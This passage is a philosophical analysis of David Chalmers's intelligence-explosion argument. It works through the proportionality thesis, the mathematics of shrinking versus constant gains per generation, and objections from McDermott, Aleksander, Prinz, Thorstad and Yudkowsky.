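Chalmers responded to the main argument by saying that AI++ need not be at level M3. He also questioned whether M2 systems really cannot create M3 ones. The theory of computation rules out creating them only for a system that relies on its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can simulate, an AI might learn to manipulate them, and an ordinary sequence of commands could then assemble an M3 machine. The AI might succeed even though it could never confirm this by testing, since an ordinary computer could pass any finite set of tests.

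Chalmers's other two replies concern the secondary argument. He saw little reason to think that humans are at level M3. Bringsjord had argued elsewhere that they are, using Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. The argument is that human mathematicians can see that such a system is consistent, so they cannot be machines that follow its rules.

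Chalmers thinks arguments of this type fail. Aaronson explains one reason in discussing similar arguments by John Lucas and Roger Penrose. The theorem applies to a computer only if the computer reasons within a system that never errs. Human mathematicians do make mistakes, even about whether a system is consistent. If a computer may make occasional mistakes too, the theorem no longer distinguishes it from them.

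Finally, Chalmers argued that even if humans are at level M3, AI need not be confined to M2. If people are natural systems, their abilities must come from natural processes that go beyond computation, and engineers could presumably use those processes too.

Aaronson gives an argument that counts against both of Bringsjord's. He supposes that two people will never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits. A table could then, in principle, list every possible conversation up to that length and what a particular person would say next at each point. The table is finite, so an ordinary computer could follow it. If intelligence is a matter of behaviour, as Chalmers stipulates, then the limits on what computers can do at all cannot rule out human-level AI. The same reasoning applies to AI++, because a table could also list what a superintelligent system would say.

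Such a table would not fit inside the observable universe. Someone who shares Bringsjord's doubts could therefore claim that every program capable of this behaviour needs an astronomical amount of time or memory. But Aaronson finds no compelling evidence for this complexity claim in the case of human-level behaviour. He also sees little hope of proving it, since nobody has even proved that P ≠ NP.

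## The step from one generation to the next, and the objection that gains shrink

If some method gets people to AI+, what happens next depends on how well machines design machines. Chalmers argues from AI+ to AI++ by induction, which establishes something about a whole series by showing that each member leads to the next.

Chalmers uses AI₁ for the first AI+ and AI₀ for its creator, which may be a human or a machine. The gap in intelligence between them is δ (delta), and he counts one system as "significantly" more intelligent than another if the gap between them is at least δ. AI₂ is a significantly more intelligent system that AI₁ creates, and in general AIₙ creates a significantly more intelligent AIₙ₊₁. The induction has three premises.

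1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n above 0, if there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise. The first is true by definition, and the third is mostly arithmetic, since it requires only that enough significant gains add up to superintelligence.

Chalmers derives the second premise from two definitions and one substantive claim. By definition, AIₙ₋₁ created AIₙ and is less intelligent than AIₙ. Also by definition, systems use their capacities to create intelligent systems unless a defeater stops them. The substantive claim is that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create.

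Suppose AI₀ has an intelligence of 100 on some scale and AI₁ has 110, so that δ is 10 points. AI₀ created AI₁, so it can create a system at 110. If the substantive claim is true, AI₁ can create a system at least 10 points more intelligent than any AI₀ can create, which means one at 120 or more. That system is AI₂, and the claim applies to it in turn. Good's reasoning showed only that each machine could design a better one, whereas this version sets a minimum for how much better.

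The induction doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Chalmers gets "soon after" from a separate assumption that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the brain, which would make the later steps faster than the step from humans to AI+. How fast intelligence grows over the years therefore also depends on the generation time, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes as a pivotal but neglected parameter.

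### How large is δ?

Chalmers first describes δ as a difference, such as 10 points, but then suggests treating it as a ratio, such as 1.1, because a sceptic might deny that gains of δ, however many, must add up to the gap between AI+ and AI++. If δ is a ratio and AI++ requires a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times, then enough gains must reach AI++.

An intelligence score of 100 would take 990 generations to reach 10,000 with gains of 10 points per generation, but 49 with gains of 10%. Chalmers's argument also requires a scale on which a hundredfold increase would amount to superintelligence, and he admits that the argument will almost certainly fail on some other scales.

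If each generation is more intelligent than the last by a constant percentage, the gain in points grows with every generation. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes the hypothesis as a claim that AI will grow in intelligence at a rapidly accelerating rate and soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than its human creators. A steady 10% gain per generation would eventually produce a difference that large, but whether it would do so soon depends on how long a generation takes.

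The size of δ depends on how far the first AI+ happens to surpass its creator. If the gap is 1%, a hundredfold increase takes 463 generations. If the gap is 50%, the induction requires every later machine to improve on its designer by at least 50%, although much smaller gains would also lead to AI++. A defender can relax this requirement by choosing a δ smaller than the first gap, but that means more generations, and the thesis has to hold for all of them.

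It is also unclear whether AI₀ is one person or a team, because large teams of researchers build AI systems and no single member could do it alone. If AI₀ is the most intelligent person on the team, AI₁ surpasses that person by definition, but on its own it may be a worse designer than the team. If AI₀ is the whole team, AI₁ may not surpass it, and then there is no positive δ. Awret reports that Robin Hanson wanted to track collective cognitive achievements rather than the intelligence of individual systems, which would at least avoid comparing a team with an individual. A defender can also reply that people could run many copies of AI₁ as a team.

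### What "proportionate" means

Chalmers calls the substantive claim the proportionality thesis. He also restates it more generally, as the slightly different claim that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in design capacity.

In the version used in the induction, a gap of at least δ at one step guarantees a gap of at least δ at the next. Suppose δ is 10% and one machine is 30% more intelligent than its designer. The claim guarantees only a 10% gain at the next step, so the gains could shrink from 30% to 10%, but no further. On the restated version, a 30% gain in intelligence should bring a 30% gain in design capacity.

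"Proportionate" is a slightly misleading word, because the thesis requires each generation's percentage gain to be at least as large as the one before. In the ordinary sense, one quantity is proportional to another if it is always the same fraction of it. Chalmers illustrates the failure of the thesis with a 10% increase that leads to only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each gain is half the previous one, so the gains are proportional in the ordinary sense even though they shrink.

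Chalmers clarified the thesis in his 2012 reply. He limited it to a certain class of systems and dropped the word "always". The thesis now says that when the intelligence of these systems increases by δ, the intelligence of the systems they can design also increases by δ. The new wording still leaves open whether δ means any increase or the specific increase fixed in the induction.

The induction needs only a minimum increase in design capacity from each generation to the next, and at first it may not need even that. Suppose people already know enough to design a system with an intelligence of 200, but the first AI+ they build has an intelligence of only 110. That machine could be no better at design than people are and still build one with 120. Its successors could continue to 200 without any increase in design capacity. Beyond 200, the series would stop unless more intelligent machines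 were also better designers. Several successful early generations would therefore not establish the thesis, because the machines might only be applying what people already knew.

### The argument without intelligence

Chalmers has a second version of the argument for people who doubt that intelligence can be measured. It is about any cognitive capacity that can be compared between systems, and his main example is programming ability.

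Chalmers represents the capacity by a function G, which assigns each system a positive number. A second function, G′, measures the ability to create systems with that capacity. G′(x) is the highest value of G among the systems x can create. If the best programmer x can create scores 120 on G, G′(x) is 120.

He then needs a precise form of proportionality, which he calls strict tracking. G strictly tracks G′ if, whenever system a has more G than system b,

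G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

A capacity G is self-amplifying relative to people if people can create a system with more of it than they have, and if G strictly tracks G′, the highest level of G that a system can create, among the systems that descend from people through a line of ever-increasing G. For example, if programming ability strictly tracks the ability to create programmers, and a is a 10% better programmer than b, then the best programmer that a can create must be at least 10% better than the best that b can create.

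The proof is short.

1. Let AI₀ be people. They can create AI₁, which has more G than they have. Let δ be G(AI₁) / G(AI₀), which is greater than 1.
2. Because G strictly tracks G′, G′(AI₁) is at least δ × G′(AI₀).
3. People created AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁).
4. It follows that G′(AI₁) is at least δ × G(AI₁). In other words, AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, with at least δ times as much G as it has itself.
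5. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to each system after it, so G(AIₙ) is at least δⁿ × G(AI₀).

Since δ is greater than 1, δⁿ eventually exceeds any number, and G explodes unless a defeater prevents it. (Chalmers leaves the third step unstated.) The second step compares a machine with the people who made it, so proportionality has to hold between humans and machines as well as among machines, even though humans and machines may design things in very different ways.

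The definition of G′ depends on what counts as creating something. If people create AI₁ and AI₁ creates AI₂, people have in a sense created AI₂ too. In that sense, no machine could create anything that its own creators could not, so G′ would never increase from one generation to the next, and strict tracking would fail at the first step. Creation therefore has to be fairly direct. Chalmers requires this in a footnote, though he does so to exclude evolution, which also produces more intelligent systems from less intelligent ones. The line between direct and indirect creation is hard to draw in practice, because designers use machines as tools, and some of those tools do much of the designing.

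The thesis must also assume a limit on the designer's time and resources. Given unlimited time, a mediocre designer could try one design after another until it found whatever a brilliant designer would have found in a week. G′ would then be nearly the same for both. The thesis is interesting only if it concerns what systems can create within some reasonable limit, and Chalmers does not specify one.

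### Other capacities

An explosion in programming ability might not matter much by itself. Chalmers points out that people care about the capacities to do science, make weapons, bring about peace and be happy, and that many or most such capacities do not amplify themselves. They will explode only if they are connected to a capacity that does amplify itself.

He calls such a capacity H and requires only that G loosely track it, which is a much weaker condition than strict tracking. G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system has at least that much H. A small increase in H may need an enormous increase in G, but if G can increase without limit, H will eventually reach any level.

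The connection can even be indirect. Better designers may be no happier than worse ones but better at creating happy systems. Chalmers says happiness could then explode along with design capacity, if the designers choose to use this ability. The happy systems could be in the main line of descent or offshoots from it.

Loose tracking is enough if G increases without limit, but it guarantees much less if G grows for only a limited number of generations. If a hundredfold increase in H needs a thousandfold increase in G, as Chalmers supposes in one example, gains of 10% in G per generation produce it in 73 generations. Suppose instead that H grows with the logarithm of G, so that every tenfold increase in G adds one point to H. Raising H a hundredfold, from 2 to 200, then requires G to increase by a factor of 10¹⁹⁸, which takes 4,784 generations at the same rate. Because this still counts as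 loose tracking, the argument can establish that programming ability will explode even if scientific ability, for example, ends up not much better than before.

### Weaker versions of the thesis

Proportionality is unlikely to hold for all possible systems and forever. Chalmers accepts that doubting this is reasonable, and he suggests three ways to restrict the thesis that leave his argument intact.

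The first limits the thesis to a class of systems, such as those with a certain architecture. Chalmers needs only some property φ such that people can create an AI+ with φ, and every system with φ can create a significantly better one that also has φ. His argument still works if every other kind of system runs into diminishing returns.

This helps the defender, because one successful family of designs is much easier to believe in than a law about all minds. But someone has to describe φ without assuming the conclusion. If φ just means "able to create a significantly better system with the same ability", the thesis is true by definition for systems with φ, and the dispute is then only about whether people can build such systems. Critics could reasonably ask what one would be like.

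The second restriction is to a single value of δ, such as 10%. Increases of 10% in intelligence might always bring equal increases in design capacity, even if tiny increases make no difference to what a system can design.

The third restriction limits the number of generations. Chalmers suggests 100 as an example, as long as 100 gains of δ are enough for superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, each gain has to be at least about 4.7%. This answers objections about infinity. The laws of physics may well set an upper limit on intelligence, but that limit doesn't undermine the conclusion if it lies above AI++.

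Chalmers also mentions the possibility that two capacities might amplify each other although neither amplifies itself. Perhaps neither programming ability nor scientific judgement would keep improving itself for long on its own, but systems better at both could create successors that are better still at both.

### Three series of gains

Diminishing returns would end the growth only if the gains shrank quickly enough, as three simple series show. Each begins with a gain of 10%, and the figures are multiples of the starting level.

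| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 49 generations | Generations to a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 107 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time | 1.21 | 1.21 | never |
| 10% divided by the generation number: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 1.33 | 1.55 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |

With constant gains, the level after n generations is 1.1ⁿ. This is about 97 after 48 generations and 107 after 49.

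When the gains halve with each generation, they add up to no more than 20%, however long the series continues. With compounding, the machines' intelligence never exceeds that of the system that started the series by more than about 21.4%. Every machine is still more intelligent than its designer, but nothing resembling an explosion takes place.

The third series has no upper limit. A series of percentage gains stays below some limit only if the percentages add up to a finite total, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number. But growth is very slow. The level after n generations is roughly 1.05 times the tenth root of n, so doubling takes about 620 generations. Even at one generation per second, a hundredfold increase would take about 140 times the present age of the universe. Chalmers allows only decades, so his conclusion is false in this case for all practical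 purposes, even without a limit on intelligence.

The halving series and the third series are identical for the first two generations, so someone who observed gains of 10% and then 5% could not tell whether intelligence was approaching a ceiling or could keep rising forever. A few gains of 10% in a row would also not be much evidence that the gains will last for 49 generations.

The later version of Ramez Naam's argument, in which each successor's intelligence is twice the square root of its designer's, is close to the halving series. The ratio of each successor's intelligence to its designer's is the square root of the ratio before it, so the total increase approaches the square of the first ratio. A hundredfold increase would therefore require a first machine more than ten times as intelligent as its creator.

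### McDermott's objection and the fixed δ

Chalmers quotes Drew McDermott as calling the argument unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, will reach a limit. This is mathematically correct, and the halving series is an example.

Chalmers replies that McDermott seems to have overlooked the definitions, which require each system in the series to surpass the one before by at least a fixed positive amount, δ. Increases that shrink towards zero eventually fall below δ, so McDermott's series is not the kind the argument describes.

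The reply is right that the conclusion follows if every premise is true, and McDermott's series is no counterexample to that. But defining the generations by δ does not make machines better at designing successors. Suppose δ is 10% in the halving series. AI₁ exists, and it can create a system 5% more intelligent than itself. That is less than δ, so the system does not count as AI₂. AI₁ cannot create anything that does, so the second premise is false for n = 1.

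The argument remains valid and has a false premise. Philosophers call such an argument unsound, which is the word McDermott used. If he meant that increases in intelligence really will shrink exponentially, his description was accurate, although he needed some reason to expect it. Chalmers acknowledges that one can question the key premise, and says only that McDermott's "initial formal point" gives no reason to do so. (The wording may come from the faulty draft that the journal printed.)

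McDermott's mathematics also doesn't establish how high the limit is. Suppose each gain is 99% of the one before, so that gains fall from 10% to 9.9% to about 9.8%. The gains shrink exponentially and intelligence approaches a limit, but that limit is about 17,000 times the starting level. Intelligence passes 100 times the starting level after 65 generations, only 16 more than with constant gains of 10%. Exponentially shrinking gains would therefore be compatible with AI++ if they shrank slowly enough.

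This example also raises a problem for Chalmers's definition. If δ is 10%, the second premise fails almost at once, because AI₁'s successor is only 9.9% more intelligent than AI₁. The argument then doesn't support its conclusion, even though the conclusion is true. Lowering δ to 5% solves this, because the premise then holds for the first 69 generations, by which time the series has reached superintelligence.

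The two sides therefore need to settle how quickly gains shrink over the first 50 or 100 generations. McDermott's objection, as Chalmers reports it, includes no estimate, and Chalmers gives none either. In an earlier discussion of diminishing returns, which he complains McDermott ignored, Chalmers argues that small differences in design capacity tend to produce much larger differences in what gets designed.

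### Aleksander on machines that design machines

Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher in the symposium, seems to have come closer to attacking the thesis itself by suggesting that design capacity may have diminishing returns. According to Awret, Aleksander also thought that it is harder than Chalmers imagines to build an AI that designs machines as well as it does other things, and that people will not, in the foreseeable future, build machines that design machines as well as people do.

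Awret's wording is "machines as well as itself", which could also mean an AI that designs other machines in addition to itself. On either reading, Aleksander doubted that intelligence and design skill go together. Chalmers had noted that more intelligent systems might not be better designers, and he listed this as a way for the thesis to fail, separate from limits on intelligence and diminishing returns. A machine could surpass every human at mathematics and conversation and still contribute little to the design of its successor.

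Chalmers answers this in the second version of his argument. If intelligence and design capacity do not increase together, he can let G be a capacity closer to design, such as programming ability, and ask whether increases in G lead to further increases in G. The self-rewriting coding agents of 2025 and 2026 are some evidence that programming ability can contribute to its own improvement, although the language models inside them stayed the same. The second version does not answer the objection about diminishing returns, since gains in programming ability could shrink too.

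In his reply, Chalmers addresses only Aleksander's other argument, about the need for complete self-knowledge. He answers that people could produce human-level AI by emulating a brain in physical detail, without much theory. The theory could come later, when researchers can easily experiment on the emulation. Artificial evolution and machine learning might also take a route very different from the one that led to human intelligence, without their users needing to understand themselves.

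This is a good reply to the claim that people cannot create anything more intelligent than themselves. In the formal argument, it defends the first condition for a self-amplifying capacity, that people's G′ exceeds their G. But it does not defend the second condition, that G′ keeps pace as G increases, so it does not answer the objection about diminishing returns that Awret reports.

The worry about self-knowledge might be a reason to expect diminishing returns. If designers must understand minds like their own to improve on them, and more intelligent minds are harder to understand, each generation faces a harder task than the last. More intelligent designers would be better at the task, but nobody has shown that they would be better by enough to offset the added difficulty. Emulation would help little here because it stops at the human level. Learning and evolution would help more, as long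 as they continued to work on systems that nobody fully understood.

### Prinz's dilemma and the superteacher

The philosopher Jesse Prinz accepted more of the reasoning but drew a gloomier conclusion. By Chalmers's account, Prinz argues that if an intelligence explosion is likely, one has probably happened already. Superintelligent beings would create many simulated worlds, and simulated beings would far outnumber others, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we produced an AI++ that could threaten them. In Awret's summary, either we are already uploads and the singularity is here, or we are not and it will never come, and we are doomed in both cases.

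Prinz's argument suggests that the induction proves too much. If intelligence reliably leads to superintelligence, there is no obvious reason why ours should be the first case. But the argument doesn't show that any step of the induction is false. The creators in Prinz's story are superintelligent, so the story assumes that an explosion is possible, and their decision to destroy us would be what Chalmers calls a defeater.

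Chalmers has some sympathy with the reasoning about simulations but doubts that it leads to doom. Superintelligent beings might run millions of simulations at once and collect the statistics at the end, as scientists often do now. Most simulated worlds would then go unobserved, and their creators might be able to stop anything dangerous from leaking out. Prinz also thought that we might destroy ourselves first by more ordinary means, such as disease, weapons or environmental damage. Chalmers is content to leave that open, since it would be another defeater.

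A teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley found a better test of whether the induction proves too much, which prompted Chalmers to write a version of Good's argument about teaching. In this version, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one of the things teachers do, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

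Hardly anyone would expect this to happen, although the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests it may go wrong because it is far from clear that we can teach a superteacher, or that proportionality applies to teaching. A teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. He thinks proportionality arguably fails even in ordinary cases, and that in extraordinary ones the limits of the brain may make diminishing returns inevitable.

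He adds that a defender of the original argument can claim that designing AI differs in these respects. For example, a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have, whereas a designer can give each new machine a better one.

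## What reasons are there to believe the thesis?

The teaching explosion shows that the form of Good's argument is not enough by itself. For the argument to work for AI, something about designing AI has to keep the gains from shrinking. Chalmers gives his reasons for expecting this in about a page of the 2010 article and a few sentences of his reply.

Chalmers names three ways in which the proportionality thesis might fail: diminishing returns, a poor correlation between intelligence and design capacity, and an upper limit on intelligence close to the level of humans or their early successors. He thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle. He claims only "some plausibility" for the thesis, and only if intelligence is measured on a scale that matches our ordinary judgements of it.

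### Breakthroughs

If anything, Chalmers expects the gains to grow. He thinks a 10% increase in the capacities related to intelligence would probably lead to all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs, which would make the next generation's gain significantly larger than 10%.

David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this only restates the thesis. His objection is a little harsh, because breakthroughs are at least a mechanism by which the thesis could be true. A slightly better researcher sometimes solves a problem that no one else could, and the value of the solution may be far out of proportion to the difference in ability.

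Breakthroughs come at irregular intervals, but the induction requires a gain at every step. Suppose a machine with an intelligence of 110 discovers a new learning algorithm and uses it to build a successor with 150, a gain of 36%. If the next discovery requires an intelligence of 160, the successor cannot make it, and the series stops at 150 unless ordinary improvements supply the missing ten points. The argument therefore depends on each breakthrough bringing the next within reach. That may be true, since a researcher who is stuck on one problem can usually try another, but Chalmers gives no reason to expect it.

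### Turing and the average person

As evidence for large returns, Chalmers says that relatively small differences in design capacity between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, compared with an average human, who designs "nothing of importance".

Turing differed from the average person in more than intelligence. He had trained as a mathematician, and the 1936 paper in which he described his machine answered a question that David Hilbert had posed. The American logician Alonzo Church answered the same question independently that year, which suggests that earlier work had brought the answer within reach. Someone as intelligent as Turing but born in 1612 would have lacked the question, the logic needed to answer it, and electronics. So two people of equal intelligence could differ in the way Chalmers describes, with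 one designing a computer and the other nothing of importance. A fairer test of the effect of intelligence would compare Turing with people who had the same training at the same time.

Thorstad makes the related objection that Chalmers's comparison begins with a difference in design capacity, whereas the thesis begins with a difference in intelligence. In Thorstad's view, many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such systems. If so, the example is evidence that greater intelligence does not always bring greater design capacity, which is one of the ways Chalmers says the thesis might fail.

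Chalmers could reply by framing the whole argument in terms of design capacity, as his second version allows. Thorstad finds two problems with this reply. First, it is not obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything, so they are poor evidence that better designers create better designers. Second, it is not obvious that the gap in design capacity between Turing and the average person was small. One might infer from Turing's achievements that the gap was large, in which case a large difference in results would be unsurprising.

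Chalmers needs a way to measure the gap between Turing and the average person that doesn't depend on what they design, and he suggests none. Their designs are hard to measure too. If the average person's design is worth nothing, Turing's is infinitely better, and that ratio doesn't help us judge whether a 10% gain leads to another 10% gain.

Thorstad's other main objection is that the comparison covers a single moment in the history of computing. Sceptics can agree that proportionality held then but deny that it would hold through a long series of self-improving machines. The moment is also favourable to the thesis, because researchers in Turing's day had not yet used up the easy discoveries or run short of resources.

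This objection succeeds, although Thorstad applies it to a stronger thesis than Chalmers needs. Thorstad quotes the 2010 wording, on which gains "always" lead to proportionate gains, but Chalmers can restrict the thesis to one class of systems and a limited number of generations. At 10% per generation, Chalmers still needs about 49 generations to reach a hundredfold increase. The Turing example is a single comparison, so it is compatible with both constant gains for all 49 generations and gains that start to halve after the first. At most, it illustrates that small differences sometimes have large effects.

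### Climbing and leaping

A designer who improves a system only by small steps may get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve even though better designs exist. Some critics might expect this to happen to AI designers at or slightly above the human level.

Chalmers has two answers. One is that intelligence space has an enormous number of dimensions, so there are enormously many paths through it. A design that could vary in only one respect would be stuck whenever changes in both directions made it worse, but a design that can vary in a hundred respects is stuck only if changes in all two hundred directions make it worse.

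How much extra dimensions help depends on what fraction of directions are improvements, and most changes to a well-adjusted system make it worse. Suppose one direction in a million is an improvement. With two hundred directions, the chance that any of them helps is about 0.02%. With a hundred trillion directions, roughly the number of connections in a human brain, there would be a hundred million improvements, but a designer who tried directions at random would still need about a million attempts to find one. More dimensions make it more likely that an improvement exists, but they don't ensure that it is large or easy to find.

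His other answer is that designers can use hill-leaping as well as hill-climbing. They may see a promising region of intelligence space some distance away and move there without passing through the worse designs in between. In his reply, Chalmers treats the ordinary extension of a method as hill-climbing and says that hill-leaping can go much further.

There is good evidence that human designers can reach a new design without passing through a series of useful intermediate forms. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of the freely rotating wheel. Evolution has produced one only a handful of times, for instance inside a molecule that cells use to store energy. Half a wheel is little use to an animal, so natural selection has no such series to follow. A human engineer can imagine the whole wheel, notice a problem and change the design before building anything.

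This is a good reason to think that designers can get past places where evolution got stuck. But the thesis also requires their reach to keep growing. More intelligent designers can presumably see further, but the good regions may also lie further apart as designs improve. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can leap 10% further, but the next good region is twice as far away, it gets stuck, as a climber would. Chalmers allows that some regions may be out of reach of both climbing and leaping. He compares them to inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite numbers too large for the standard operations of set theory to build from smaller ones. He still thinks climbing and leaping can take designers far beyond ordinary human capacities.

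### Where evolution stopped

Chalmers has a better case against the suggestion that humans are already near an upper limit on intelligence. He accepts that physics and the principles of computation may impose a limit, but says it would be surprising if evolution had just happened to reach it.

In his reply, Chalmers extends McDermott's point that the least intelligence needed for civilisation is unlikely to be the most that is possible. He thinks it would be surprising if the two were even close. "Computational space is vast," he writes, and evolution's path through it was not directed at intelligence. He admits he has no conclusive argument for the possibility of AI++.

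McDermott's point is persuasive because people probably are near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation. As Yudkowsky notes, brains of essentially the same design produced all the technology in recorded history. If much less intelligence had been enough, some earlier species would probably have started a civilisation. The minimum depends on how much intelligence farming, writing and government require, while the maximum depends on physics and computation, so there is no obvious reason for the two to coincide.

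Chalmers's extension of the point is a little weaker, since it would take less of a coincidence for the maximum possible intelligence to be close to that of the most intelligent human than to equal it. His conclusion also requires quite a large distance between them. If the maximum were halfway between the most intelligent human and AI++, AI+ would be possible but AI++ would not, and his conclusion would be false.

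Biology gives the thesis some further support, because factors unrelated to the limits of intelligence constrained the evolution of the human brain. Yudkowsky points out that the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy and that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. He doubts that the birth canal is the whole explanation, since some people have unusually large heads and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Natural selection also favors intelligence only to the extent that it leads to more surviving descendants. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme human intelligence, had one child. A designer of machines can ignore these constraints, except that machines also need energy.

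There is probably plenty of room for intelligence above the human level. That removes one way for the thesis to fail, but it does not address diminishing returns. Systems a thousand times more intelligent than people might be possible but unreachable, because each generation's gain is only half the previous one's.

### What the same arguments would do for teaching

The superteacher parody is a useful test here, because a good argument for proportionality in AI design should not work equally well for teaching.

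The Turing comparison works equally well for teaching, where there was no explosion. Socrates taught Plato, and Plato taught Aristotle. Someone could argue that these men were only somewhat better than ordinary teachers, that their pupils were vastly better than ordinary pupils, and that teaching therefore amplifies itself. The argument from breakthroughs also carries over, since a 10% better teacher might discover new ways to teach. But Aristotle's most famous pupil, Alexander the Great, is not known for his teaching.

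The arguments about leaping and room above the human level carry over less well, because teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have. Chalmers also does not mention that pupils start as children, so most of a teacher's work is bringing them up to a level the teacher reached long ago. A machine can start as a copy of its designer, so all the work can go into improving it.

In his reply, Chalmers limits his doubts to teaching. He does not concede that they affect the argument about AI, but he leaves it to the argument's defenders to show that they don't.

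### Thorstad's reasons to expect slower growth

Besides arguing that Chalmers's evidence is thin, Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence could grow very fast for a long time. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level.

He first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict sustained growth that takes machines as far above people as people are above mice. Such growth would be extraordinary, so predicting it requires extraordinary evidence, and a period of fast growth is not enough. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

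Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface are easy to fool and get caught first, which leaves the deeper, warier ones. He cites drug development, where the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad says that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

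He then turns to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster. He also cites physical constraints, such as the energy chips consume and the size of transistors, which are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

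Some of this is compatible with Chalmers's conclusion. Thorstad argues against claims of growth so rapid that he thinks even doubling intelligence every two years may be too slow, because a thousandfold increase would then take twenty years. Chalmers allows decades for reaching AI++. If AI++ means a hundredfold increase, growth of just under 10% a year would achieve it in fifty years.

Physical constraints, such as a shortage of energy, may also count as defeaters and not as failures of the thesis. The argument about computing power concerns what hardware does for performance, while the thesis is about what intelligence does for design. It matters most if designers can improve their machines only by giving them more hardware. (Chess ratings are also an odd measure of linear progress, because each rise of a fixed number of points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor.)

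The argument about ideas is the most relevant to proportionality. Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true, but the researchers' ability compounds too. Suppose each 10% gain in intelligence is 5% harder to achieve than the one before. After 49 generations the work is about 11 times as hard, but the machines are 107 times as intelligent. If their ability to do research rises in proportion to their intelligence, each generation takes less time than the last.

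If each gain is 15% harder than the last, difficulty grows faster than the machines improve. After 49 generations the work is about 940 times as hard, and a generation takes nearly nine times as long as the first. The thesis then fails for any fixed limit on a designer's time. Chalmers's conclusion might still be true, because if the first generation took a month, all 49 would take about 14 years. So besides knowing that ideas get harder to find, we need to know how fast they get harder compared with how fast the machines improve, and how long the first generation takes.

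### Yudkowsky's case for strong returns

Yudkowsky, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Chalmers's remark that the proportionality thesis is the key issue and treats the thesis as an open problem. He asks how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much better a system becomes at improving minds when it uses its intelligence to improve its own mind.

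Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of further neutrons to which each neutron led. If k is below 1, the reaction dies down. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. In Chalmers's terms, k can stand for one generation's percentage gain divided by the previous generation's. It is 0.5 if the gains halve each time, and 1 if they stay the same. Yudkowsky says he does not mean this as an argument by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent.

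His main evidence comes from human evolution. If each improvement in the brain had been much harder than the last, the later stages should have taken much longer, but they did not. He estimates that it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and about 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. Brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, at a steady or somewhat increasing rate. He adds that if returns had been diminishing sharply, other species should have come close to catching up, and none did.

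One objection is that natural selection on the brain may also have grown stronger as our ancestors came to compete more with their wits, which would have hidden the diminishing returns. Yudkowsky thinks this could have happened, but only to a limited extent. A mutation with a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and if it does, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N.

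A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, which would take about 875 generations. If the advantage shrank a hundredfold, the chance would be 0.06% and the time about 87,500 generations, or roughly two million years, so evolution would more or less have stopped. This limits how far the reproductive advantages can have shrunk, but Yudkowsky grants that sexual selection may have given a large reproductive advantage to people who were only slightly more intelligent.

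He also discusses whether the large gap between people and chimpanzees came from a change that could happen only once. People have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees do not, but there are far more people, and they can talk, write and build on what others have learned. If the crucial change was the ability to accumulate knowledge, machines cannot repeat that gain, because they will already have the ability. Yudkowsky doubts that so young a species has already crossed every important threshold. Machines might, for example, transfer complete skills to one another or rewrite their own code. He admits that historical records of growth can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains.

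To get from evolution to an explosion, he imagines replacing the steady pressure of natural selection with the efforts of the improving system itself. In the simplest version, constant pressure raises intelligence by equal amounts in equal times. Now let the pressure be proportional to the system's own intelligence I. A system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so

dI/dt = cI

for some constant c. Intelligence then grows by the same percentage in each equal period, as it would if the proportionality thesis held and every generation took equally long.

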